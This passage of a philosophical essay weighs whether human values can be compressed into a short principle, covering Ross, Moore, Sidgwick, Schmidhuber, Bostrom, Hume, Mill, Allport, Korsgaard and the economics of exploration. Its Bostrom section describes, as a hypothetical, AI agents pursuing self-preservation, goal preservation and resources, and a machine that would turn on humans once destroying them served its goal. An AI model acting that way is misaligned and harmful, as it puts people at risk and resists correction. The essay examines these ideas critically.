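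W. D. Ross, whose list of four goods appeared earlier, tightened the comparison by holding pleasure equal. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asks readers to imagine two worlds with the same amount of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. The second pair has equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but the pleasure goes to the virtuous in one world and to the vicious in the other. The last two worlds differ only in that the people in one understand far more about the universe. Ross expected readers to prefer the virtuous, just and knowledgeable worlds, and each preference adds a good other than pleasure to his list.

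Ross's comparison is clean because it holds pleasure equal, but it shows only that virtue or knowledge counts for something, which could be so little that it matters only in a tie. Preferring the richer of Moore's two worlds shows more, because it means giving up some pleasure. Sidgwick would probably have questioned whether anyone can imagine either philosopher's worlds accurately. In real life virtuous people make others happy, and a reader may still expect that effect after Ross has ruled it out.

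Moore also held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts:

$$V(A \text{ and } B) \neq V(A) + V(B).$$

Moore called such wholes organic unities. Freedom, for instance, might be worth little to people in misery and a great deal in a life that is otherwise going well. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of a life that does not improve with more pleasure, because the added pleasure puts it out of balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) sets out both arguments.

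Because of organic unities, a short list of goods could still need a long description. If the values of Frankena's eighteen goods added up, eighteen numbers would be enough to describe their worth. If every combination could have a value of its own, there would be $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations to evaluate, even ignoring how much of each good was present. A few rules about balance might generate most of those values, so this figure is an upper limit.

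Moore was an unusual kind of monist. He believed that all good things share one simple property, goodness, which nobody can define. His single foundational value therefore comes with no description of which things have it.

### Intuitions that evolution may explain

The comparisons of worlds depend on intuitions, which some modern hedonists distrust. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick partly with an evolutionary debunking argument. Such an argument explains a moral belief by its usefulness in reproduction and concludes that people would probably hold the belief whether or not it was true. Special concern for one's own relatives is an obvious candidate for debunking, but selection would hardly have favoured equal concern for the good of strangers, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer think people arrive at by reasoning.

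Such an argument seems to undermine judgements about pleasure and pain too, because natural selection explains why injuries hurt. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the judgement that pain is bad rests on knowing what pain is like. A person in agony knows directly what is being judged, and needs no inherited moral feeling to conclude that it is bad.

The reply is plausible, but while knowing what pain is like may establish that pain is bad, it cannot establish that nothing else is. For that, the debunking argument has to discredit every intuition in favour of knowledge, virtue, freedom and the rest. An evolutionary explanation is easy to find for some of these intuitions, such as those favouring loyalty to a group, but is guesswork for others. The argument therefore weakens Ross's and Moore's evidence without making it worthless.

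### How much simplicity is worth

Monists also claim to explain value better than pluralists do. A pluralist's list raises the question of why these items, and no others, are valuable. A hedonist can answer that they all produce pleasure. If two theories fit people's judgements about equally well, the simpler and more coherent one seems preferable.

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of the same book, replied that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. His facts were the convictions that thoughtful people still hold after comparing them with one another. One is that having made a promise is a reason to keep it, apart from any good that keeping it would produce. If keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 101 for James, a theory that tells people only to produce as much good as possible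 requires them to break the promise. Ross thought that nearly everyone would reject this, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

Ross's critics found cases that fit the simpler theory better. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge imagined someone who promises to replace a violin string by four o'clock the next day, but before the repair the violinist falls ill and will never play again. Hardly anyone thinks the promise still binds, and the obvious explanation is that keeping it would do no good. Ross answered that both parties had taken for granted that the promise would lapse in such circumstances. But it is hard to see why they would, unless they thought the point of the promise was the good it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) recounts the exchange in full, and neither side wins outright.

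Ross, the leading pluralist, also shortened his own list. He began with what appear to be seven basic duties and folded two of them, justice and self-improvement, into the duty to produce as much good as possible. He stopped at five because he thought that going further would distort the facts. David Phillips, a sympathetic modern reader, would cut the five to four by dropping the duty not to harm others. He explains what is distinctively bad about harming people by the badness of wanting to harm them. Ross accepted some reductions and rejected others case by case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all attempts to simplify morality fail.

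### Choosing without a common measure

Sidgwick's final argument for happiness as the only ultimate good is practical. People sometimes have to choose between truth and beauty, or decide how much suffering an ideal is worth. Anyone who rejects this view needs some other standard for comparing ideals with one another and with happiness. Sidgwick wrote that he could not find or construct a systematic answer worth serious consideration.

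Bernard Williams, a British critic of utilitarianism, called the assumption behind this argument "utterly baseless". People weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without supposing that beauty is a form of money or that both are forms of some third thing. Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which the argument conflates. Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A reader can judge one poem better than another without a unit of poetic merit, so lacking a unit does not prevent comparison.

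The expected utility formula gives every outcome a single number, but this doesn't support Sidgwick's view that one value underlies the rest. The number measures how strongly an agent prefers the outcome, and is not itself something the agent wants. An agent could have many terminal values and still make consistent choices.

An agent with several values needs some method of trading them off against each other, and a full description of its values has to include that method. Fixed weights would add little to the description, but many pluralists think they are not enough. Thomas Nagel, for example, relies on what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which is revealed more in particular decisions than in general principles. An obvious objection is that this makes good choices mysterious, and John Rawls called a theory without stated priorities "but half a conception". If Nagel is right, though,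 nobody can at present briefly describe how to make these trade-offs. The pluralist answer to Sidgwick therefore supports incompressibility more than the mere existence of several values does.

Pluralists also point to regret. If two options differ only in how much of one thing they contain, it is odd to regret taking the larger amount, yet people who choose rightly often regret what they gave up. Thomas Hurka has shown that a monist can explain some of this. If only pleasure counts, it is better to give one person ten units of pleasure than to give another person five, but the second person then gets nothing, and that is worth regretting. Williams would answer that the loss can be a moral one, which a theory based only on the total cannot accommodate.

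### Curiosity as progress in compression

A more recent proposal for simplifying human motives comes from the theory of description length itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes that agents find something interesting when it helps them to compress their experience better than they could before. An agent stores everything it has observed so far, and a program inside it, the compressor, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Write $C_t(h)$ for the number of binary digits that the compressor at time $t$ needs for the record $h$. After the compressor has learned something, the agent receives the reward

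$$r_{t+1} = C_t(h) - C_{t+1}(h).$$

Both terms use the same record, so the reward measures what the agent has learned about it. A blank wall gives almost no reward because the compressor can already encode it in a few digits. Television static gives none because no amount of learning will shorten its encoding. The agent is rewarded when it finds a pattern it hadn't already learned. A scientist who discovers that one law covers thousands of separate measurements gets a large reward, and Schmidhuber thinks that a listener who grasps the structure of a piece of music or the point of a joke gets a smaller one.

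*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) repeats an objection by Rayhawk that some things which count as interesting by this definition, such as sequences from a simple hidden program, do not interest human beings. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. Suppose a machine picks a seed of 256 binary digits, prints a million digits and only then reveals the seed. Before the seed appears, the compressor has to store about a million digits. Afterwards, if it already has the generator's program, it needs to store little more than the 256 digits of the seed. The agent's reward is the reduction, more than 999,000 digits, and it can earn as much again with each new seed. An agent that cared only about this reward might spend its whole life watching the machine, though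 a person would quickly get bored.

Looks adds that people discount the future hyperbolically, which means they give immediate rewards so much weight that their preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. He argues that people therefore like rewards whose structure keeps satisfaction from coming too early, and that this structure often matters more to them than compression progress. A detective novel that withholds its solution until the last page would be an example, since the reader could learn the pattern much sooner by starting at the end.

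These objections damage the theory as a complete account of curiosity and art, though much of it may still be true. They also concern a narrower claim than the one Yudkowsky attributes to Schmidhuber. In the words Looks quotes, the drive explains "essential aspects" of curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and jokes, a list that doesn't include hunger, friendship or justice. Since the theory explains only part of what people value, and does so imperfectly, it is weak evidence about whether anything could explain all of it.

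### How long is hedonism?

Even if hedonism is true, someone writing it out for a reader with no human background would need to define pleasure, and the concept may not be simple. The pleasure of solving a proof and the pleasure of a hot bath may have little in common apart from the word. Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, which would require ranking the kinds. The writer would also need to define pain and specify how much pleasure offsets a given amount of it.

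Sidgwick complained that "pleasure" suggests only the coarser feelings, and wanted it to cover any desirable consciousness. This definition makes hedonism easier to believe, because the enjoyment of truth or beauty now counts as pleasure. But "desirable" then needs explaining, and a full account of which states of consciousness are desirable might be as long as Frankena's list.

According to Chang, monists who keep their single good simple are less likely to account for the choices people find difficult, and they move closer to pluralism as they make it more complicated. Some monists avoid a list by holding that whatever a person desires is good. This principle is short because it is an indirect specification, which refers to the person's desires without listing them, and its full content is as long as those desires. It also implies that foolish or mistaken desires count. James Griffin, who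 worked out one of the best-known theories of this kind, counted only informed desires, and admitted that such qualifications direct attention to the qualities of the things desired.

A hedonist also has to decide how to count minds, including whether two computers running exactly the same happy experience are twice as good as one. A simple learning program might store its reward as a number, and a programmer could make that number ten times larger without making the program any happier in a sense that most people would recognise. The hedonist has to say at what point a program, an insect or a damaged brain no longer counts. They also have to choose between total and average happiness, because adding a billion mildly happy people to a very happy world raises the total and lowers the average.

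Infinite worlds cause trouble even if everyone agrees about pleasure and minds. Imagine infinitely many people, each with one unit of happiness, and then give each of them a second unit. Everyone is better off, but the total is infinite both times, so comparing totals finds no improvement. If there are infinitely many people at $+1$ and infinitely many at $-1$, the total depends on the order of counting:

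$$(1 - 1) + (1 - 1) + \dots = 0,$$

$$(1 + 1 - 1) + (1 + 1 - 1) + \dots = \infty.$$

Both sums include the same people. A rule could require counting outwards from some point in space, but the choice of point would need a justification, and some worlds may have no convenient arrangement in space.

Choosing between total and average happiness adds one binary digit to a description of hedonism once both options are defined, and picking one of eight rules for infinite worlds adds three. The definitions add far more length than the choices. Hedonism might fit on a page if pleasure turned out to be a single physical process that a few equations could identify in any brain or machine, but it would be much longer if recognising pleasure required thousands of separate facts about nervous systems. Nobody knows which is the case, so neither hedonists nor their opponents can yet claim to have shown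 whether the description is short or long.

### The record of failed reductions

Yudkowsky cites Bentham and Schmidhuber as examples of reductions that did not work, and he treats the many unsuccessful attempts as a warning to anyone with a new one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the attempts were to succeed if a short principle existed. Suppose that a person starts out thinking it equally likely that there is one and that there is not. Suppose also that, if there is one, each serious attempt has a 5 per cent chance of finding it and winning general acceptance. After twenty independent failures, the probability that a short principle exists is

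$$\frac{0.95^{20}}{0.95^{20} + 1} \approx 0.26.$$

That is a substantial drop from 0.5, but it still leaves roughly one chance in four. The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favors Yudkowsky's argument, because many of the attempts are variations on pleasure that philosophers reject on the same few intuitions about freedom, knowledge and desert. If the twenty amount to only five independent attempts, the probability falls only to 0.44. If evolution or habit has made those intuitions unreliable, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe, philosophers could have had a correct principle since Bentham and wrongly rejected it. Long failure has also come before success in other subjects. Astronomers spent many centuries modeling planetary motion with combinations of circles before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses.

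Past attempts to find one underlying value mostly provide evidence about very short principles. "Pleasure is the only good" and its best-known rivals each fit in a line, and each conflicts with judgements that many people keep after thinking carefully. That makes it unlikely that any single sentence in ordinary words captures what people want. It is much weaker evidence about whether ten pages could, because hardly anyone has tried to write them with the precision a programmer would need. The closest anyone has come is Ross's revision of his own list, which he cut from seven duties to five before he thought the facts prevented further reduction.

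## The case that ends come from reasoning about means

Ross inferred duties from people's moral convictions. Other writers start with a single goal, or with only the ability to reason about means, and try to derive the many things people want. One claim is that human ends are stand-ins for a single goal, so anyone who knew the goal could work out the ends. If true, this would make human values compressible. Another claim is that an agent can acquire new ends by reasoning about means. This might not make values compressible, because the ends an agent acquires could depend on everything that has happened to it.

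### Rebuilding a chess machine

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not calculate most games to their end. It looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function of about 8,000 parts. An online critic of Yudkowsky used the machine to argue that complicated values need not be precious. Anyone who threw away all 8,000 parts but remembered that the aim was to win at chess could build a different evaluation function that played as well. Engineers who insisted on keeping the old function while trying to improve the machine would only hold it back. The critic thought human values were implementation details too, like the parts of that function.

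The part about chess is right. A game has three possible results, and the rules fit on a few pages. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, so a machine that checked 200 million of them a second would need more than $10^{104}$ years. Deep Blue didn't have that time, so it relied on a scoring rule with 8,000 parts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, showed that a machine can work out such scores for itself. It started with the rules, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the older kind.

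The aim of winning still does not determine which evaluation function Deep Blue had. Suppose that an engineer could move each of 8,000 scores slightly up or down without affecting how often the machine won. There would then be $2^{8000}$ equally good functions. By the counting argument, for nearly every one of them

$$K(f \mid g) \approx 8000,$$

where $f$ is the function and $g$ is the rules of chess together with the aim of winning. Nobody who only wants to win needs those 8,000 binary digits, but somebody who cared about the function itself would need them all.

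Another participant in the discussion made this reply with a thought experiment. If Deep Blue had feelings, and took joy and meaning from carrying out its 8,000 parts whether or not it won, then replacing those parts with something that won just as many games would be a disaster for the machine. It would have no reason to care that its programmers had wanted it to win.

A chess program such as Deep Blue normally scores a queen highly, but it will give up its queen once it has calculated that the sacrifice forces checkmate. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a shortcut in planning, which a planner should drop wherever it stops working. Getting into the car is usually a good step towards buying chocolate, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. In contrast, couples who use contraception keep having sex even though it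 doesn't lead to reproduction.

### Whether a value answers to its source

The two sides disagree about whether people have any reason to defer to the process that produced their values, even if they agree on every fact about chess and evolution.

People sometimes do defer to the source of a rule. A clerk who makes three copies of every form will usually stop on learning that the departments that needed the copies have closed, but the clerk already shared the rule's purpose of getting the forms to the people who needed them. If a farmer has children in order to have help with the harvest, learning this does not give the children a reason to prefer harvesting to music. Our relation to natural selection is much more like the children's relation to the farmer than the clerk's relation to the rule. The case for deferring to natural selection is even weaker than the case for deferring to the farmer,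 because the farmer at least wanted something, whereas "reproductive success" only describes which genes spread.

Learning where a want came from can still lead someone to give it up. One participant in the same discussion said he would happily edit out his taste for salt and sugar, which he regarded as an accident of history, and perhaps replace it with more exotic tastes. Another wanted to be rid of the human hatred of outsiders because it clashed with his reasoning and his wider altruism. Neither wanted these changes in order to have more descendants. They judged some of their evolved wants by other evolved wants, which doesn't help show that both sets derive from one goal.

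Suppose somebody nevertheless rebuilt a set of motives from reproductive success alone and judged the result by the number of descendants. The best motives might be those of the creatures in *Thou Art Godshatter* that want only fitness. These creatures would have at least as many descendants as human beings, but they would want hardly anything on Frankena's list for its own sake. The critic could fairly call Deep Blue's rebuilt function as good as the old one because everybody involved wanted to win.

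Another candidate for the single goal is the agent's own satisfaction. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have attached more importance to that choice than to any other. Yudkowsky compares this answer to a programming error that mixes up two types of number. Utility belongs to outcomes, such as the son being alive, and expected utility belongs to actions. The mother pushed her son because that action had the highest expected utility, but her goal was his survival, not the feeling of importance attached to her choice.

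Some of the things people call values may be only means to other ends. A commenter in *On the fragility of values*, an online discussion, claims that people have hundreds of instrumental values, and that leaving one of them, such as autonomy, out of a list of ultimate preferences makes no difference. The commenter adds that the world can produce a lot of something without anyone aiming to, as it does with carbon dioxide.

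Power stations emit carbon dioxide because burning fuel is a convenient way to generate electricity, and they would stop if their owners found a better one. Similarly, an agent that gave people autonomy only as a means would take it away if it found a better means. Anyone in the managed town who wants freedom for its own sake would notice the difference.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

Some writers avoid picking a single goal by asking what an agent would pursue whatever its goal was. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain basic drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file their tax returns to avoid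 trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would call that a drive.

Bostrom lists five aims of this kind. The first is self-preservation, since an agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists. The second is what he calls goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent whose goals had changed would no longer work towards its present ones. The others are better reasoning and information, better technology, and more resources. Even a modest goal can make resources useful. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so.

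Decision theorists can say exactly how useful a piece of information is. They measure it by how much it improves the best available decision:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_A EU(A \mid i)\big] - \max_A EU(A),$$

where $i$ is what the agent might learn and $A$ is an action. Take Yudkowsky's example of the man whose sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Suppose that one patient in ten is allergic and would die from the drug, while the rest would all recover with it. A test for the allergy would let the brother withhold penicillin if his sister turned out to be allergic, leaving her the usual 0.3 chance. Her overall chance of living would rise to

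$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.93,$$

so the test is worth 0.03. Finding out who discovered penicillin is worth nothing by this measure, because the brother would do the same thing either way. As Bostrom points out, the calculation assumes that knowledge has no value of its own.

Frankena's eighteen entries line up with the five aims as follows.

| Frankena's entry | Nearest of the five aims | What the aim leaves out |
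|---|---|---|
| Life, consciousness and activity | Self-preservation | Consciousness; the lives of others |
| Health and strength | Self-preservation | The health of others |
| Pleasures and satisfactions | None | Everything |
| Happiness and contentment | None | Everything |
| Truth | Better reasoning and information | Truths that change no decision |
| Knowledge, understanding and wisdom | Better reasoning and information | Understanding for its own sake |
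| Beauty | None | Everything |
| Aesthetic experience | None | Everything |
| Virtue | None | Everything |
| Love, friendship and cooperation | None | Everything |
| Just distribution of goods and evils | None | Everything |
| Harmony in one's own life | None | Everything |
| Power and achievement | Resources, better technology | The experience of achievement |
| Self-expression | None | Everything |
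| Freedom | Self-preservation, resources | The freedom of others |
| Peace and security | Self-preservation | The security of others |
| Adventure and novelty | None | Everything |
| Good reputation | None | Everything |

Seven entries have a rough counterpart and eleven have none. Compared more generously, four of the eleven have some use as means. Cooperation, a good reputation and the habit of keeping promises all help an agent that depends on others, and an agent may try new things for as long as doing so is useful. The remaining seven are pleasure, happiness, beauty, aesthetic experience, justice, harmony and self-expression, which account for much of what people say makes life worth living.

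Even the seven counterparts are unreliable, because an agent drops a means when it stops being useful. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain, which it needs less once it stops moving. A person who valued understanding for its own sake would not want to lose part of their brain on retiring, even if they needed it less.

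Bostrom did not offer his list as a substitute for human values. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of π. It could have good reasons to pursue all five aims on the list without acquiring scientific curiosity, concern for others or a taste for the simple pleasures of life.

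Some people hope to found ethics on such aims. The reader of Yudkowsky's article who argued that any being must value survival first, and then freedom, was attempting something like this. A more general proposal is that people should treat as valuable in itself whatever nearly every agent would want as a means. This is attractive because the list is short and doesn't depend on the peculiarities of human beings.

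But the argument for each item on the list depends on the agent wanting something else. Resources help a hospital treat patients and a paperclip maker make paperclips, but an agent with no other goal would have no use for them. Resources do not become an end for any agent just because many agents want them as a means.

These agents also agree on less than it seems. Each has reason to preserve its goals, but the goals differ. Each also has reason to acquire matter and energy, which it may have to take from the others. On Bostrom's account, the machine that calculates π might cooperate with human beings while that produced more digits, but would turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them. An ethics built on these shared aims would provide no grounds for objecting to this.

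### Hume's limit

David Hume's account of motivation is an objection to the second claim, that reasoning about means can produce new ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people use reason to discover what is true and what causes what, but that these discoveries move them to act only if they already want something. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. In a later work, he describes a man who exercises for the sake of his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man can give no further reason. If Hume is right, reasoning can lead people to want the means to an end, but only if they already want something for its own sake.

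Bostrom describes several cases in which an agent would still have reason to give itself a new final goal. Suppose an agent keeps missing out on good deals because its partners don't trust it to do its part. If it could rewrite its goals and let its partners inspect them, it could make keeping its commitments a final goal. It would make this change to serve its old goals, but afterwards it would keep its word even when breaking it would serve those goals better, since otherwise its partners would have been wrong to trust it. Hume can accept this, because the agent changed its goals for the sake of something it already wanted.

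A person who decides to have a child may do something similar. They may not care for children at the time, yet predict that they will come to value their own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may want to become someone who cares about another in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it. In both cases, the person acquires the new final value by acting on one they already hold.

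Reasoning about means could also shorten a set of values. If part of an agent's utility function takes up a lot of storage and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete that part. This compresses the agent's values, but only by removing what it expects hardly ever to need. It gives the agent no reason to delete values such as friendship and health, which affect decisions every day.

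### Money, the sea and a career

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a means can become an end. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles and is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it so strongly with the pleasures it brings that some come to want it for itself, and a miser may care more about having it than about spending it. Mill said the same of power and fame. He gave a more hopeful account of virtue, which he thought people first value because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. In his view, those who come to love virtue for itself want it as part of their happiness rather than as a means to it.

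Mill used this account to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire. The account makes the claim easier to believe, but it also makes a full statement of what people ultimately want much longer. If one person's happiness includes money and another's includes virtue, the statement has to list what each person's happiness includes, and "happiness" is only a name for what is on the list. Mill also takes the original pleasures for granted. Money could not have become appealing if people had not already liked food, warmth and the other things it buys.

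It is also doubtful that the miser has reasoned at all. Someone who thought clearly about means would notice that money they will never spend does nothing for them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests that people probably do not store the whole history of how they came by their values, so the miser may still want money but have forgotten what it was for. In that case, some ends come from forgetting what they were a means to.

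The American psychologist Gordon Allport turned such cases into a general theory in 1937, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. He was arguing against psychologists who traced adult motives to the drives of infancy. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he has become rich. A good craftsman goes on doing careful work when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport compared an adult motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it. He also cited an experiment in which a researcher painted rats' ears with collodion, an irritating liquid that dries to a film. The rats scratched, and a month later they were still scratching more than untreated rats, although their ears no longer showed irritation.

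Allport's theory conflicts with Hull's, which implies that the sailor's longing should fade once he no longer needs the pay. The rats are weak evidence either way, because an animal can scratch out of habit without wanting to. The examples of the sailor and the craftsman are more persuasive, though the sailor may be missing his old companions and the craftsman may be protecting his opinion of himself.

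A larger difficulty is that Allport gives no rule for which means become ends. People carry keys and fill in tax forms for fifty years without coming to value either for its own sake. Presumably sailing and careful work suit human beings in some way that tax forms do not. If so, that fact about human beings does not follow from reasoning about means, and a description of the sailor's values would have to include it, along with the fact that he went to sea.

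The American philosopher David Schmidtz gives reasoning a larger role. His article "Choosing Ends" (1994) describes maieutic ends, a term he takes from the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by acquiring further ends, and his example is choosing a career. Suppose a student wants a career she can devote herself to. She compares law with medicine and chooses medicine. If things go well, she comes to care about medicine and her patients for their own sake, and hardly thinks of them as a means to having a career. Her original wish has been met and no longer guides her. Unlike the miser, she acquired her new end for a good reason, which she could explain.

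Schmidtz's account answers a common reading of Hume, according to which nobody can have a reason to want something for its own sake. It still leaves much unexplained, including why the student wanted a career. A bare wish to stay alive might be enough to start from, since people who have something to live for may take better care of themselves, but that wish would also need explaining.

Wanting a career doesn't by itself give someone a reason to choose medicine. She chooses it because she was already interested in biology, or already hated to see people in pain. Without such feelings, counting grains of sand would do just as well, if she could come to care about it.

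She can enrol, study and spend time with patients, and then find out whether she cares, but she cannot make herself care just by concluding that it would be useful. Whether she comes to care depends on what people in general, and she in particular, are able to love. Schmidtz shows how a person with some ends can reasonably acquire more, but we could not tell which ends she had acquired from knowing only that she had reasoned well.

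### What the duty to take the means presupposes

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, thinks that Hume's view cannot support even a rule about taking the means to one's ends. In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) she argues that a rule can bind people only if they can break it. She imagines a man in his thirties called Howard, who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty but refuses because injections horrify him. If a person's end is whatever he wants most when he acts, Howard's end is to avoid injections, and he has chosen an excellent means to it. By that standard, nobody ever fails to take the means to their ends.

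We can call Howard irrational only if we hold that he has reason to pursue a longer life even while his dread is stronger. Korsgaard concludes that no one is required to take the means to an end unless something gives the end itself authority. If she is right, Hume's position is unstable, because it has rules for means but none for ends.

A follower of Hume can retreat to a weaker rule, that people should either take the means or give up the end. Howard breaks this rule if he still intends to live past fifty but refuses the only treatment that would let him. He could satisfy it equally well by having the injections or by abandoning the intention. The rule seems enough to explain his mistake without any view about which ends are worth having.

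Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would show only that some ends must have authority, not which ones. She tries to settle which ones with a further argument from Kant, that people who treat their own ends as worth pursuing must value their capacity to set ends, and must then value the same capacity in everyone else. That would be a short principle with moral content, but philosophers dispute whether each step follows. The principle would also leave people free to choose most of their ends, so it would not replace a description of what they choose.

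Her argument also concerns what people ought to do, which is separate from how good they are at finding means. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only that skill, and illustrates the difference with the British philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and he may well have been right, but the man could still be brilliant at finding ways to satisfy it, such as getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

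## Whether an efficient agent would come to seek novelty and care for others

Yudkowsky argued in two essays from 2009 that a description of human values cannot leave out novelty or care for others. It could leave them out if every competent agent would end up seeking novelty and caring for others anyway. There is an unusually good case that novelty and cooperation, two entries on Frankena's list, follow from reasoning about means. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants, and an agent that treats everybody badly will run out of partners.

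### Which repetitions people mind

Yudkowsky observes in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that nobody gets bored with living under the same laws of physics, and hardly anyone gets bored with breathing. But playing one level of a video game forever would be dreadful, and changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not help. He suggests that people tolerate repetition in low-level processes that support everything else, such as cell division, and in very general activities, such as thinking, but want novelty at the levels in between. Roughly, something is novel in this sense if it offers something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. This is close to Schmidhuber's account of what makes things interesting, except that Yudkowsky treats novelty as one value among many.

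He explains the desire for novelty, like the taste for sugar, as a useful means that selection made attractive in itself. By contrast, an agent with a single simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would use some of its resources to look for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. Meanwhile, it would follow the best method it knew. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less, until it was just repeating one method.

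Some readers of the essay offered simpler accounts of boredom. Several pointed out that people seldom get bored with a means to an end. A player presses the jump button thousands of times without minding, because jumping gets the character somewhere. Another reader described boredom as a signal that the current activity is neglecting a person's other goals. If that fully explained boredom, a description of values would not need to list it separately, since any agent with many goals would switch between them.

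But switching between goals does not require novelty. A weekly timetable could give food, company, music and exercise their proper shares of time with the same meals, songs and conversations every week. An agent that wanted only a balance between its goals would be satisfied with this timetable, but most people would be sick of it within months.

### How long exploring pays

An example, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows why an efficient agent might stop exploring. Suppose the agent has $T$ steps left, and at each step it can try a new option or return to one it has already tried. Each option has a fixed payoff, which the agent learns only by trying it, and the payoffs of untried options are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

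Let $x$ be the best payoff found so far. A new option pays 1/2 on average, so trying one costs the agent $x - 1/2$ at this step. The new option beats $x$ with probability $1 - x$, and when it does, the improvement averages $(1-x)/2$. The agent can enjoy that improvement for the remaining $T - 1$ steps, so one more trial pays while

$$\frac{(T-1)(1-x)^2}{2} > x - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The two sides are equal at

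$$x = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}+1}.$$

With 100 steps left, this threshold is about 0.91. An untried option has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, so the agent needs about 11 trials to find one that does.

| Steps in a lifetime | Payoff at which the agent stops exploring | Average number of trials | Share of lifetime spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 11 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 101 | 1% |
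| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

These averages are slightly too high, because the threshold falls as time runs out, which saves the agent about one trial. The falling threshold also means an agent that has stopped exploring never has a reason to start again. In a lifetime of a million steps, it would do the same thing about 999,000 times in a row.

The result depends on how the payoffs are distributed. If they had no upper limit and enormous ones occasionally appeared, the search could take up a fixed share of the agent's life however long it lived. The example also assumes that each option's payoff stays the same over time.

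### When the world keeps changing

Suppose a foraging agent knows two patches of berries. The nearer patch always yields 0.6 a day. The farther patch yields either 1 or 0 a day, and each night it has a 1 in 10 chance of switching between those two yields. The agent visits the farther patch, finds it empty and goes back to the nearer one.

After ten days, the chance that the second patch is full has risen to about 45 per cent. If the agent looks again and finds it empty, it loses the 0.6 it would have gathered at the first patch. If the patch is full, it will stay full for ten days on average. The agent gains an extra 0.4 on each of those days and then loses 0.6 on the day it finds the patch empty, a net gain of 3.4. The average gain from looking again is therefore

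$$0.45 \times 3.4 - 0.55 \times 0.6 \approx 1.2.$$

The same calculation applies no matter how many earlier visits to the patch were disappointing. Ten days may not be the best interval, but while the agent has plenty of time left, another visit will always be worth making eventually.

This supports the claim, made by a reader of *In Praise of Boredom*, that boredom is a "universal instrumental value". The reader argued that an agent searches a largely unexplored space badly if it keeps sampling the same part, and that Yudkowsky's paperclip maker settles into a routine only because it has run out of things worth finding. In other discussions the same reader described getting stuck in repetition as a common fault in goal-directed systems, which any competent agent would learn to correct. That seems right as far as behaviour goes. Yudkowsky's picture of an agent that settles down for good requires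 a world that doesn't change, or one that the agent can predict without observing it.

But this exploration may not resemble human novelty-seeking. The foraging agent could spend its whole life moving between two familiar patches, and it would never visit a third that it knew to be poor, however unusual the berries. It leaves the second patch only when the berries run out, whereas a person might want a change while there were still plenty. If a flag showed when the second patch was full, the agent would stop checking and miss nothing, but a tourist who reads in a reliable guidebook that the food is better at home may still want to go abroad.

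The critic gave the example of a gold-mining agent that would get bored with unprofitable research but never with digging. The critic thus concedes most of what Yudkowsky claims, because such an agent has a good procedure for noticing wasted effort but would dig the same hole for a million years without wanting anything new.

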